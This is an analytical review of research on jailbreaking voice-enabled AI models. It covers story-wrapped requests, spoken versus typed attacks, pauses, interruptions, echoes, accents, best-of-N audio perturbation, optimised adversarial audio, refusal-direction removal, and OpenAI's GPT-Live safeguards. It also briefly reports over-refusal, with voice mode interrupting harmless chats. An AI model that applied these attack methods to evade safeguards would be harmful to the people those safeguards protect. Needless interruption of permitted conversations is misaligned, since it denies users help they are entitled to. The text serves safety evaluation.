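The complete version worked best when the user set the scene and waited for ChatGPT to agree to play before introducing the plot. When the user said everything in one turn, ChatGPT answered 18 questions instead of 22. In Chinese, ChatGPT answered 22 questions with the same story and nine when asked directly, so changing the language made little difference.

A story probably works partly because, as in the chord game, the user never plainly asks for something forbidden. Fiction is also a legitimate use of a chatbot. A thriller writer may need a convincing swindler, and a model that refused to write about any crime would be of little use to novelists.

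The study's headline comparison, a rise in success rate from 0.033 to 0.778, exaggerates the effect of the stories because its baseline is the failed text jailbreaks. Compared with direct questions, a fairer baseline, the stories still more than tripled the success rate.

The yes-or-no labels also don't show how harmful the answers were. In one attempt counted as a success, ChatGPT planned a bank robbery with a safecracker, a lookout and a getaway driver, much of which is familiar from heist films. The same story failed to get instructions for a chemical weapon.

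### Which system was answering?

Shen and colleagues describe GPT-4o's voice mode as able to interpret tone and emotion directly, but the app they tested couldn't have done this. Willison (2024) explained on 15 May, in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*, that the app still used a cascaded system.

OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), published later that month, still described AVM as a future release. A first small group of subscribers got it on 30 July, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Rolling Out More Natural Advanced Voice Mode for ChatGPT* (2024).

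GPT-4o therefore received the stories as text. Consistent with this, a neutral, a female and a male synthetic voice got exactly the same score on every topic. But this is weak evidence, because OpenAI also found no difference between voices when it tested GPT-4o with audio.

The experiment shows that someone with a phone could talk ChatGPT into forbidden answers in a few seconds, but not that speech weakens refusals. Typing the stories might have worked just as well, since the model would have received nearly the same words. Long jailbreaks probably had the same problem in AVM, because it also used silence to detect the end of a turn. But the paper's broader claim, that voice mode opened a new way to attack the model, needs evidence from a model that receives the audio itself.

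### The same words, typed and spoken

In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) put 246 harmful requests, both typed and in a synthetic voice, to 12 models that accept audio. GPT-4o graded the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as a success for the attacker. People who checked 180 of the grades nearly always agreed with them.

On average, 17.0% of typed requests and 21.5% of spoken requests succeeded. The higher spoken average comes from two models. Speaking raised the success rate from 9.6% to 58.9% for LLaMA-Omni and from 12.6% to 41.5% for VITA-1.0. Without those two, speech would look slightly safer, with an average success rate of 15.8%, compared with 18.2% for typing.

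That would also be misleading, because two other models, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, gave far fewer harmful answers to spoken requests. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor performance with audio. A model that can't follow a request is unlikely to give a useful answer to it. Speaking raised the success rate for each of the remaining eight models by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points.

Both commercial models were in this group. GPT-4o answered two of the 246 requests when they were typed and eight when they were spoken. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 10 when they were typed and 14 when they were spoken. These increases are small, and someone who got a refusal in text would nearly always have got one in speech too.

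Peng and colleagues looked for an explanation inside some of the models. In LLaMA-Omni, harmful and harmless requests produced clearly different internal patterns when typed, but the patterns were hard to tell apart when the requests were spoken. That would have made it hard for the model to apply what it had learned from text about refusing. Qwen2-Audio distinguished harmful from harmless requests in speech as well, and its success rates were almost equal, at 6.9% for typed requests and 7.3% for spoken ones. These results fit the idea that protection carries over to speech when a model treats the two forms alike, but a few models aren't enough to establish it.

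The synthetic voice doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. Six volunteers also recorded all the requests, and their recordings succeeded 21.5% of the time on average, close to the rate for the synthetic voice. But the volunteers were reading prepared sentences, which isn't the same as talking to a chatbot at home.

*SPIRIT* (2025), by contrast, reports that LLaMA-Omni answered no forbidden requests, whether in text or in clean speech. Chance can't explain the difference between this 0% and another team's 58.9%. The two teams probably differed in their choice of requests, their grading or the way they ran the model, so a score for spoken requests depends partly on the test.

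### Does the model have to hear the request?

*RedVox* (2026) compared how models responded to the same harmful requests given as text alone, as text with an irrelevant sound attached, and as speech. Among the open models, whose weights anyone can download, harmful answers broadly became more common at each step. This suggests that adding audio may weaken a refusal even when the request itself is typed.

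Even when the audio was just silence or noise and the request was still typed, one model, Voxtral, gave up to 20% more harmful answers than with text alone. Perhaps any audio makes the input unlike the examples from which the model learned to refuse.

Six of the 12 models in JALMBench, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-Omni, require audio, so the researchers attached one second of silence to each typed request. If silence also makes these models refuse less often, their scores on typed requests are too high, and the true gap between typing and speech is wider than reported.

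### Other languages

Shen and colleagues found little difference between English and Chinese, but their system worked from transcripts. When Peng and colleagues translated their spoken requests into nine other languages, the average success rate fell from 22.1% to between 6.5% and 18.9%. They suggest the models had too little training data in those languages.

GPT-4o, which handles many languages, didn't follow this pattern. It answered 3.3% of the requests in English, 7.7% in Arabic and 1.2% in French.

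*RedVox*, by contrast, reports more harmful answers outside English. Voxtral gave harmful answers to 28% of requests in Spanish and French, 15 percentage points more than in English.

Both results make sense if a model can learn to answer questions in a language before it learns to refuse in that language. A model with very poor Russian gives few harmful answers in Russian. As its Russian improves, it may give more of them until its developers train it to refuse in Russian too.

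### Stories, this time with real audio

A researcher needs to present the same story as speech and as text to find out whether Shen's stories would have worked better on a model that receives audio. Two teams have run this test with DeepInception, a jailbreak that hides a request inside several layers of fiction. The table compares how often it succeeded with how often plain requests did.

| Requests | GPT-4o: typed / spoken | Gemini 2.0 Flash: typed / spoken |
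|---|---|---|
| Plain, Peng and colleagues | 0.8% / 3.3% | 4.1% / 5.7% |
| Story, Peng and colleagues | 2.0% / 24.8% | 15.0% / 31.7% |
| Story, Yu and colleagues | 44.4% / 48.6% | 86.1% / 88.0% |

In the first team's tests, the story worked far more often on both commercial models when spoken than when typed. With GPT-4o, it succeeded on five of 246 requests in text and 61 in speech. But on the ten open models, the average success rate fell from about 42% in text to 21% in speech, possibly because some of them couldn't follow a long spoken story. The drop was largest for SALMONN, from 68.3% to 1.6%, even though it answered plain requests equally often in both forms.

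In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the same jailbreak on the 520 requests in AdvBench, a standard collection, again with GPT-4o as the judge. They found only small differences between typing and speech when the voice was synthetic and neutral. Their result for spoken stories is better known because they report gains of up to 26 percentage points, but those figures come from using commanding or friendly voices and choosing the best of five styles.

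Even the small differences are uncertain. The paper gives two figures for Gemini's score with the neutral voice on these requests, 84.0% and 88.0%, and the typed score is between them at 86.1%. GPT-4o's results are more consistent: its scores were four to seven points higher for speech than for text on three collections of requests. But when people recorded 20 of the stories in an ordinary voice, GPT-4o answered nine, compared with ten in text, and Gemini answered 12 in both forms.

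The story mattered much more than whether it was spoken or typed. On another collection, JailbreakBench, plain requests in a neutral voice succeeded 1.0% of the time with GPT-4o and 4.3% with Gemini. With the story added, they succeeded 47% of the time with GPT-4o and 88% with Gemini.

Yu and colleagues also tested an open model, Qwen2.5-Omni, which gave fewer harmful answers in speech than in text. They found that only 13.1% of the failed spoken attempts were real refusals. In the others, the model stopped too early, repeated itself endlessly, or did both, so those failures are not evidence of safety.

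### Why do the studies disagree?

The two studies' results differ more for typed requests than for spoken ones. The same jailbreak, when typed, succeeded against GPT-4o 2.0% of the time in one study and 44.4% in the other. The studies used different versions of GPT-4o, different requests and different instructions for the judge, and neither shows which of these mattered most. Comparing a typed score from one study with a spoken score from the other would therefore be meaningless. Only comparisons within a study are worth much, and they need the same request, model and judge.

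The number of attempts also matters. Peng and colleagues tested a method that rewrites each request in 40 persuasive ways and counts a success if any of them works. GPT-4o answered 74.4% of the requests in text and 82.9% in speech. If every rewording had the same independent chance of success, about 3.3% per typed attempt and 4.3% per spoken attempt would be enough to produce these figures. Forty tries can therefore give a high success rate to an attack that usually fails, and can widen a gap of about one percentage point between text and speech to 8.5 points.

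Some collections of requests can't settle the question at all. *Audio Jailbreak* (2025) describes one with 1,495 spoken jailbreaks, all of which had first got past ChatGPT in text. Choosing only typed successes gives typing a head start. It's like asking whether people sing better in the shower than on stage, but inviting only professional singers. The collection is still useful for comparing models with each other. (The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes collections of this kind, which mostly read text aloud, from others such as Jailbreak-AudioBench, which test changes to the sound.)

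Researchers also count different things. Some report how often a model refuses, and others report how often it gives a harmful answer, but many replies neither refuse nor give a harmful answer. Peng and colleagues noticed that Gemini 2.0 Flash and SALMONN often replied with little more than "Sure". A study of refusals would count this as a failure, while a study of harmful answers would count it as safe. A follow-up question might have shown which was right, but most of these tests allowed only one turn.

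In most of these studies, researchers sent recordings to a model through an API or ran the model themselves. Both methods avoid the interruptions that spoiled Shen's long jailbreaks, so a three-minute recording is more likely to succeed than a person talking to the app. They also skip some of the checks that a product like ChatGPT adds around its model.

### Newer models

Willison noted that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model of GPT-4o's generation until GPT-Live arrived. But two studies from the first half of 2026 tested newer commercial models.

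*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with matching typed and spoken requests in English and Chinese. It has more than 8,700 test items on openly harmful subjects alone. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the open-ended answers. Without a jailbreak, the models refused spoken requests about as often as typed ones, and Google's newer Gemini models refused spoken requests more often. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of English requests in text and 92.1% in clean audio.

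Long conversations broke down refusals of both typed and spoken requests. After several turns of role-play and misleading argument, most models refused fewer than 15% of typed requests. They refused spoken requests somewhat more often. Peng and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-4o and Gemini with a story told in a single turn. Wang and colleagues had no typed results for GPT-4o, so the two studies can't be compared on that model.

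Wang and colleagues suggest that the models prioritized helpfulness more in text, where they wrote long, detailed answers, and more often gave short refusals in speech. If so, the models appear safer in speech partly because their spoken replies are shorter.

Short replies can leave out help that the user needs. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) considers someone who has been hurt in a conflict with another person and may be unable to type. A good reply might acknowledge their distress, warn them of the danger and tell them what to do, but a very short spoken reply can't fit all of this. A test that only counts harmful instructions would not detect what was left out.

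*RedVox* included GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI released to developers in May 2026. It was the safest model in the study. None of the commercial models gave unsafe answers more than 3.1% of the time, while Voxtral did so in about a quarter of cases. However, the researchers classed many of GPT-Realtime-2's answers as safe by accident, so its low rate of unsafe answers doesn't mean it recognised and refused every harmful request. Neither study covers GPT-Live, which came out later and, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, launched without an API.

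The clearest case of a current model being less careful in speech involves private information. Wang and colleagues gave models a secret, such as an account number or access key, and asked them to repeat, format, check or save it. The models were supposed to avoid restating the secret. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed it 23.9% of the time in text and 77.7% in clean speech. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash disclosed it 68.5% of the time in text and 89.8% in clean speech, even though, when asked, it nearly always identified the spoken material as sensitive.

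It's debatable whether the models should have refused. The user had just supplied the secret, so repeating it told them nothing new, and reading a number back is a normal way to check that a voice assistant heard it correctly. But a chatbot that reads an account number aloud on a train, rather than showing it on a screen, shares it with everyone in earshot.

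## Can the sound of a request weaken a refusal?

OpenAI's testers noticed in 2024 that background noise, echoes and poor recordings could make GPT-4o less safe. They saw a similar effect when someone interrupted the model's answer, on purpose or by accident. In the system card, OpenAI calls the evidence "anecdotal" and gives no figures.

OpenAI tested 27 English voices from a wide range of countries and found that the speaker made no difference. For GPT-Live, OpenAI says only that red teamers tried "audio-specific perturbations" and that later rounds of testing confirmed its fixes. It gives no results for noise or interruptions.

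Outside researchers have since tested this more systematically by keeping the words of a request the same and changing the sound or the timing. They mostly used open models, which are easier to run thousands of times, so their success rates are a poor guide to how often the same methods would work on ChatGPT.

### Pauses and interruptions

Timing matters more with a full-duplex model, which may start answering before the user has finished. The beginning of a request can be misleading, as with the question about killing weeds, so the model may agree during a pause, before it receives the part of the request that should determine its answer.

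Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Intent Arrives Late* with 98 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair began with the same words, but one ended harmlessly and the other harmfully. The researchers inserted a short silence before the ending and used a language model to judge whether each full-duplex model began to help. The table compares the results for no pause and the longest pause they tried.

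| Model | Helped with harmful requests: no pause / pause | Helped with harmless requests: no pause / pause |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 60% / 74% | 99% / 100% |
| Moshi | 32% / 43% | 61% / 59% |
| VoiceChat-11B | 3% / 12% | 77% / 81% |
| FLM-Audio | 46% / 18% | 72% / 38% |

Three of the models helped with more harmful requests after a pause. FLM-Audio helped with fewer, but it also helped with only about half as many harmless ones, so the pause seems to have made it less useful rather than more careful. The judge counted a model as helping even if it only asked a question to proceed, so these figures are higher than the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

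Xiao and colleagues tested whether a pause anywhere in the request would have the same effect. In 25 of the harmful requests, they moved the same silence to a point after the harmful purpose had become clear. PersonaPlex helped with 13 of the 25 without a pause, 20 with the early pause and 15 with the late one, which suggests that the position matters. Moshi helped with 9, 12 and 11 respectively, and these numbers are too close together to establish much.

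A model that starts speaking early doesn't always comply more often, though. With the shortest pause, PersonaPlex began talking too soon in a third of the sessions but helped with no more harmful requests than before.

Interruptions are harder to study because the user has to say something, and the words themselves may weaken the refusal. In *DuplexJail*, Roh, Chandran and colleagues (2026) therefore played the same recorded phrase, which nudged the model to start giving instructions, at different moments. On 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, interrupting PersonaPlex with the phrase raised the attack success rate from 6.5% to 40.3%. Playing it after the model had finished answering still raised the rate to 31.2%. About 25 points of the 34-point increase therefore came from the phrase itself, and only about nine from the timing.

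Even those nine points may overstate the effect, since Roh and colleagues chose the phrase by testing it on PersonaPlex with the same requests. On 200 requests from another collection, HarmBench, the best-timed interruption succeeded 25.7% of the time and the late version 23.7%. Another model, BayLing-Duplex, gave far fewer harmful answers when interrupted, but this may not have made it any safer, because an interruption can also cut an answer short.

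Ordinary interruptions seem to weaken refusals very little. In *MTR-DuplexBench*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) gave models ten harmful requests in a row. In one version the user waited for each answer to end, and in the other the user cut in. Moshi refused 91.0% of the requests when the user waited and 90.7% when the user cut in, and Freeze-Omni refused more than 99% in both versions. These results suggest that what the user says during an interruption matters more than the interruption itself, though OpenAI's testers may well have seen interruptions weaken GPT-4o's refusals.

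### Accents, echoes and moods

The lead researcher of *DuplexJail* had earlier worked on accents. *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025) used requests from AdvBench to test five open models that normally refused nearly all of them. The classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers as safe or unsafe.

When requests were spoken in ordinary American English, 2.0% of the answers were unsafe. The figure was 2.5% for Kenyan, Singaporean, Australian and other English accents, and 11.4% when the speech synthesiser read the English text in voices designed for other languages, such as Japanese or Arabic.

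The paper calls the two kinds of accent "natural" and "synthetic", but a synthesiser produced both. A Japanese computer voice reading English may mangle words in ways that no Japanese person would, so the 11.4% is weak evidence of how models treat people with foreign accents. The 2.5% is better evidence, and it is consistent with OpenAI's finding that the speaker's voice made no difference.

Echoes had a much larger effect. When the researchers added echo to the recordings, the most effective version raised the rate of unsafe answers from 2.0% to 17.6% in English and from 12.3% to 41.6% in German. A whisper effect raised one model's rate by 42 percentage points in German but hardly at all in English. The researchers suggest that distortion had less effect in English because the models were trained on more English speech.

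These results support what OpenAI said about echoes, but they probably overstate the danger. A model that recognizes only part of an echoing request may give an unsafe answer that wouldn't help anyone carry out the request.

The speaker's emotion has a less consistent effect. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) synthesised the 520 AdvBench requests in a neutral tone and in five emotions, each at three strengths. People checked all 8,320 clips, and the researchers played them to ten models.

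The emotion that drew the most unsafe answers varied by model. The open model MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave unsafe answers to 3.3% of requests spoken in a neutral voice and 8.0% of those spoken in an angry one, rising to 16.9% for the angriest. SALMONN 7B, another open model, gave unsafe answers most often when the voice was neutral. The rate for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed between 2.8% and 4.8% whatever the emotion, compared with 1.4% for typed requests.

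Feng and colleagues emphasise that moderate emotion was often more dangerous than strong emotion. This was true of only five of the ten models, and they looked only at the emotion that had produced the most unsafe answers from each model. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, that emotion was disgust, and 17 of 520 answers were unsafe at low strength, 32 at medium and 26 at high. These results are weak evidence for a general pattern.

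After the chord game, an obvious experiment would be to sing a forbidden request or ask it over a guitar, but nobody seems to have published one. The closest study mixed background music into spoken requests, but it changed several other things at the same time and didn't isolate the effect of the music.

### Asking thousands of times

For *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues had people record 159 harmful requests and wrote a program that randomly altered each recording's speed, pitch and volume and added background sounds. The program kept trying new versions until the model gave a harmful answer or it had made 7,200 attempts.

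OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime, the developer version of the model behind Advanced Voice Mode (AVM), eventually answered 71% of the requests. Gemini 1.5 Flash also answered 71%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 59%, and the open model DiVA 87%. The researchers read every answer their automatic grader flagged, and counted partial help as a success.

The models generally withstood single alterations, and many of the researchers' other audio attacks failed. Repeated attempts succeeded, as they can against any refusal that fails only 2% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

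Real attempts aren't independent, partly because a model tends to repeat a refusal and partly because some requests are much harder to get answered than others. Suppose that half the requests have a 4% chance per attempt and the model never answers the other half. The average is still 2%, but after 100 attempts only about 49% of the requests will have succeeded, which is nearly all of those that can. Hughes and colleagues found signs of this in their text experiments, where mostly the same requests were hard to get answered across different models.

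The researchers found that a simple formula described the results well:

−log(S) = a × N^(−b)

Here S is the share of requests answered after N attempts, and a and b are numbers fitted to each model. As N grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and S slowly approaches 100%. The table uses an invented example in which 10% of requests succeed within ten attempts. It compares the formula's results when b is 0.3 to those expected if every attempt on every request had the same independent chance of success.

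| Attempts per request | Same independent chance | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 65% | 32% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 56% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 75% |

In this example, making ten times as many attempts always raises the success rate, but by less than simply multiplying the chances would suggest. The formula is also useful for testing, because Hughes and colleagues could use the first 1,000 attempts to predict the audio attack's success rate after 7,200 to within 2.5 percentage points on average. They suggest that the method might eventually get any request answered, but this goes well beyond the range they tested.

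Altering the sound of a request worked better than repeating the request unchanged. Models choose their words partly at random, so even an identical recording can get a different answer the second time. To account for this, the researchers replayed the original recordings 500 times. The altered versions succeeded on three times as many requests as the originals with GPT-4o Realtime, and on nearly five times as many with Gemini 1.5 Pro. But luck still played a large part. When the researchers replayed altered recordings that had already worked, they got another harmful answer only 15% of the time.

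This weakness also appears in text. Hughes and colleagues scrambled letters and changed capitals in typed requests, and after 7,200 attempts GPT-4o had answered 87% of them, compared with 71% for speech. But Gemini 1.5 Pro answered more requests in speech than in text, by about ten percentage points. Models seem to be sensitive to many kinds of irrelevant changes, and there are a great many ways to change how a request sounds.

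*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* reports a newer test that used far fewer attempts, with ten open models and 100 harmful requests. The models answered 7.1% of the requests when asked once in a plain voice. When the researchers tried 20 versions of each request with different speakers, accents, emotions and languages, the success rate was 45.8%. With 20 altered versions of the recording, it was 22.3%. Changing the language also changes the words, so the 45.8% doesn't reflect sound alone. If each of the 20 attempts had had an independent 7.1% chance, about 77% of the requests would have succeeded at least once. Both actual rates were lower, which is another sign that attempts tend to fail together.

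In the same test, wrapping a request in a story worked 37.6% of the time with a single attempt. Preparing and trying 20 different voices took about 75 seconds per request, while the story took 12. Making thousands of attempts by hand on a phone would be impractical. At ten seconds each, 7,200 attempts at one request would take 20 hours, giving the provider plenty of time to notice. Repeated sampling is mainly a danger when an attacker can automate it. It is also a good way for developers to find out how often a model fails.

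### Audio optimised against a model

Random changes are inefficient because most of them do nothing useful. An attacker who can examine a model's internal calculations can instead work out which changes will help.

The attacker starts with a recording, x, and chooses an answer, y, that the model would normally not give. The aim is to find a small change to the sound, d, that makes this answer as likely as possible:

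maximise P(y | x + d), while keeping d small

P(y | x + d) is the probability that the model gives the answer y when it receives the changed recording. Keeping d small means a listener would notice little or no change.

One second of digital speech can contain 24,000 numbers, and an attacker could adjust any of them. Because a model is a mathematical function, an attacker with a copy can calculate how a tiny change to each number would affect the probability of the answer they want. They change all the numbers slightly to make that answer more likely, then recalculate and repeat. Without this calculation, they would have to try combinations at random, which would be hopeless with so many numbers. Developers train models with the same mathematics, but they adjust the model instead of the recording.

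A closed product such as ChatGPT returns only its reply, so an outsider can't do this calculation. An outsider can still search more cleverly than Hughes's program did. The toolkit in *Audio Jailbreak* adjusts a few properties of a recording, such as its timing and loudness, uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one, and checks that the request keeps its meaning. Adjusting a few properties is much cruder than adjusting every number separately.

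Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *I am bad*, looked for audio that would get a model to comply with many requests, not just one. They tested it on 140 harmful prompts that their model refused without it. Because they had optimised the audio on hateful material, they analysed the prompts about hate separately to see whether the effect extended to other subjects. They also gave the model 20 logic problems to check whether it could still answer coherently.

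They also investigated how the model interpreted the sound, partly by running it through a speech recogniser. In their paper on accents, Roh and colleagues describe these jailbreaks as encoding "imperceptible linguistic features". If that's right, the optimised sound works a little like hidden speech, and the attack is more like adding words to a request than adding noise.

Optimised audio often depends on details of one model. Another model may convert sound into numbers differently, so a change that steers the first may have no effect on the second. Playing the audio through a loudspeaker also distorts it, because the speaker reproduces some frequencies badly, the room adds echoes, and the microphone adds noise. An attacker can allow for this by optimising the sound across many simulated distortions. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* describes methods that improve both transfer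 to other models and playback through the air, but it gives no success rates for either and doesn't test the methods in its own experiments. So there is little evidence here that playing such a clip to ChatGPT on a phone would work.

An attacker also has easier options. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, used a synthesiser to read text jailbreaks aloud. On recent models whose internals the attacker could not access, these worked about as well as attacks designed for audio, and often better. Someone who has a copy of a model can also weaken its refusals by training it further, even on harmless audio, according to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026).

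Optimised audio would be more worrying if a stranger hid it in a song or video to influence someone else's assistant. That would be closer to prompt injection than to a jailbreak, and the audio would still have to work when played through a loudspeaker to a different model from the one it was optimised on.

### Why might refusals depend on sound?

The usual explanation is that developers use mostly text to teach models to refuse. Roh and colleagues proposed this for their results on accents and echoes, but those results don't test it, because they show only that harmful answers became more common, not what changed inside the models.

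In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) studied five open models, each built by attaching an audio component to an existing text model. They compared the models' internal activity for 588 harmful spoken requests and 588 harmless ones on similar subjects, and found the pattern that distinguished the two groups. Then they removed this pattern at different points and measured how strongly the model still tended to start its answer with a refusal.

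In Qwen2.5-Omni, the score for harmful requests averaged 6.85, where anything above zero favours a refusal. Removing the pattern in the middle of the text model lowered the score to −0.25, while removing the corresponding pattern where the audio enters the text model changed it by about 0.01. A pattern the researchers found using only typed requests had 99% of the effect of the one from speech. The model seems to refuse spoken requests largely by reusing what it learned from text.

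Removing the pattern turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, but none in another model, DeSTA2.5. Only the harmless requests followed a few templates, so the pattern partly reflected how the requests were phrased. With more natural harmless requests, the effect in Qwen2.5-Omni was about a quarter as large, though still much larger than in an early part of the text model.

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* also supports this account. In the models it discusses, fine-tuning usually leaves the audio component unchanged but still weakens refusals because it changes the text model. The paper argues that these refusals are fragile because nobody has reinforced them with safety training on audio.

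The evidence on how models represent harmful speech is less consistent. *SARSteer* (2025) describes an attempt to make Qwen2-Audio safer by adjusting its internal activity, and concludes that the model's activity for speech was a poor basis for the adjustment and that text was a better source of refusal signals. But Peng and colleagues found that the same model separated harmful from harmless spoken requests, and Foo and Lee could tell the two apart almost perfectly inside Qwen2.5-Omni. Foo and Lee's results suggest a partial explanation, which is that a distinction researchers can detect at one point inside a model may have almost no influence at that point on the model's answer.

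Chen and colleagues add a complication. If a model treats speech and text alike, its refusals should carry over to speech, but so should its weaknesses. They express this as a limit on how much the two can differ:

|P(harmful answer to speech) − P(harmful answer to text)| ≤ √(δ/2)

Here δ measures how differently the model represents spoken and typed versions of the same requests. If δ is 0.02, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. A jailbreak that works 80% of the time in text must work at least 70% of the time in speech, and a model that gives harmful answers to 5% of plain typed requests can give them to at most 15% of spoken ones. Once δ reaches 2, the limit is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than that.

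This plausibly explains the echo results. A clear recording produces much the same internal activity as the typed words, so the model refuses. An echo may shift that activity away from the patterns produced during safety training while preserving enough of the meaning for the model to answer. Too much distortion would make the request unintelligible and therefore harmless.

The account is still a guess, because Foo and Lee used only clear synthetic speech. Someone could test it by repeating their measurements while gradually adding an echo to the same recordings. If the refusal signal faded while the model could still transcribe the request correctly, gaps in safety training would be the likely cause. If transcription errors appeared first, the simpler explanation would be that the model complied because it misrecognized the request.

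## How have providers responded, and has it worked?

OpenAI built GPT-Live to make conversations more natural, and used the change of model to rework the safeguards of Advanced Voice Mode (AVM). It gave the new model safety training in the main areas of risk, added checks that run during a call, and published test scores for both generations. GPT-Live scored much better than AVM on requests for help with crime, but results on emotional matters were mixed. OpenAI has published less about the rules on sound, and its main documents on GPT-Live don't mention singing.

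### What happens during a call

If someone asks GPT-Live how to forge a prescription, the voice model gets the request first, and its safety training may make it refuse. If the question needs a web search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live can pass it to a text model, which has had separate safety training and may also refuse. At launch, the text model was GPT-5.5. Since September it can also be GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's release notes.

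Other parts of the system check what the user says and what GPT-Live generates. If they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer the answer in a safer direction, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show support resources on screen. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call.

Having several options matters most when the user is in distress. Hanging up on someone who has just mentioned suicide could do harm, so OpenAI adapted the support ChatGPT already offered for such conversations, including crisis helplines.

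The checks have to work while the conversation's transcript is still changing. Uberti and Malkani don't say whether the checks use the provisional transcript or wait for the final one that OpenAI's server keeps for the company's logs.

Passing work to a text model helps enforce rules about content but not rules about sound. The text model can refuse to explain a crime, but it doesn't produce the audio, so it can't stop GPT-Live from humming an answer or giving it in someone else's voice.

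The arrangement also limits what a user gains by jailbreaking only the voice model. An internal OpenAI group concluded that GPT-Live on its own couldn't plausibly reach the company's "High" level of dangerous capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Someone who wanted expert help with a weapon would probably have to get the request past the text model too.

Outside ChatGPT, this protection depends on the developer. Companies that build on GPT-Live can connect it to any model, agent or service they operate, and their application has to handle permissions and confirmations. If a hotel connects its booking line to a model that rarely refuses requests, callers won't get GPT-5.5's refusals.

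### How much safer is GPT-Live?

OpenAI compared GPT-Live with AVM in two tests. One used recordings from people who had agreed to share their voice conversations. The table shows the scores, where 1 is perfect. The "mini" models are the smaller versions.

| Real requests | AVM | GPT-Live-1 | AVM mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
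| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

For the other test, OpenAI generated difficult requests from its safety policies and turned them into speech.

| Synthetic requests | AVM | GPT-Live-1 | AVM mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
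| Self-harm | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Sexual content | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Personal data | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Gore | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Hate | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The clearest gain is on illicit behaviour. If the score is the share of acceptable answers, AVM failed on 26% of the real requests and GPT-Live-1 failed on 3%.

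But OpenAI built the real-request test around cases that AVM had handled badly, which favours any successor. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 100 out of 1,000 requests, and 40 of those failures are on the same requests. A tester combines the 100 requests that the older model failed with 300 chosen at random from the other 900. The older model passes 300 of these 400 requests, or 75%. The newer one passes 60 of the first 100 and about 280 of the rest, or about 85%. The newer model scores ten points higher even though the two are equally safe.

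The 23-point gain on illicit behaviour is probably too large for selection alone to explain. GPT-Live-1 also scored 34 points higher on the synthetic test, which supports this. OpenAI aimed that test at AVM's weak subjects too, but wrote the requests from its own policies rather than collecting AVM's actual failures, so the selection bias should be smaller.

GPT-Live-1 scored lower than AVM on emotional reliance, the category concerning people who come to depend on a chatbot emotionally. It scored 0.82 on the real requests, compared with AVM's 0.88. The drop is more worrying because the requests were selected in a way that favoured GPT-Live.

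OpenAI says the drop isn't statistically significant, but it doesn't say how many requests it used. If the two models had answered separate random samples, a difference of this size would usually be significant with about 270 requests each, so the sample was probably smaller. A test that small could easily miss a real decline. The gain on illicit behaviour would be significant with only 50 requests per model.

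GPT-Live-1 scored 0.91 on emotional reliance with synthetic requests, well above AVM's 0.72. OpenAI says results on synthetic and real requests differ because real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and may include persistent attempts to steer the model. The real requests are therefore a better guide to how the model handles a lonely person who talks to it every evening.

The test with real requests may not have measured the effect of sound. OpenAI says it transcribed the recordings, generated the model's response and evaluated it. If GPT-Live was answering the transcripts, the test left out background noise, accents and tone of voice. In the synthetic test, the model received audio.

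The scores also don't show how often GPT-Live refuses harmless requests. A model that refused everything could score very well on the illicit behaviour test. OpenAI measured over-refusal for GPT-4o in 2024, but it doesn't give a figure for GPT-Live or report how often the new checks interrupt a call by mistake. The system card therefore doesn't show whether GPT-Live cuts off fewer harmless conversations than AVM, which interrupted users talking about broccoli and Roman emperors.

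OpenAI already had a way to make a fairer comparison. Before the launch, Uberti and Malkani's team sent a growing share of real voice sessions to both AVM and GPT-Live at once, though users heard only AVM. The engineers were looking for delays and crashes, but they could also have scored both models' answers for safety on the same ordinary conversations. The comparison would still have been imperfect, because users were replying only to AVM's answers.

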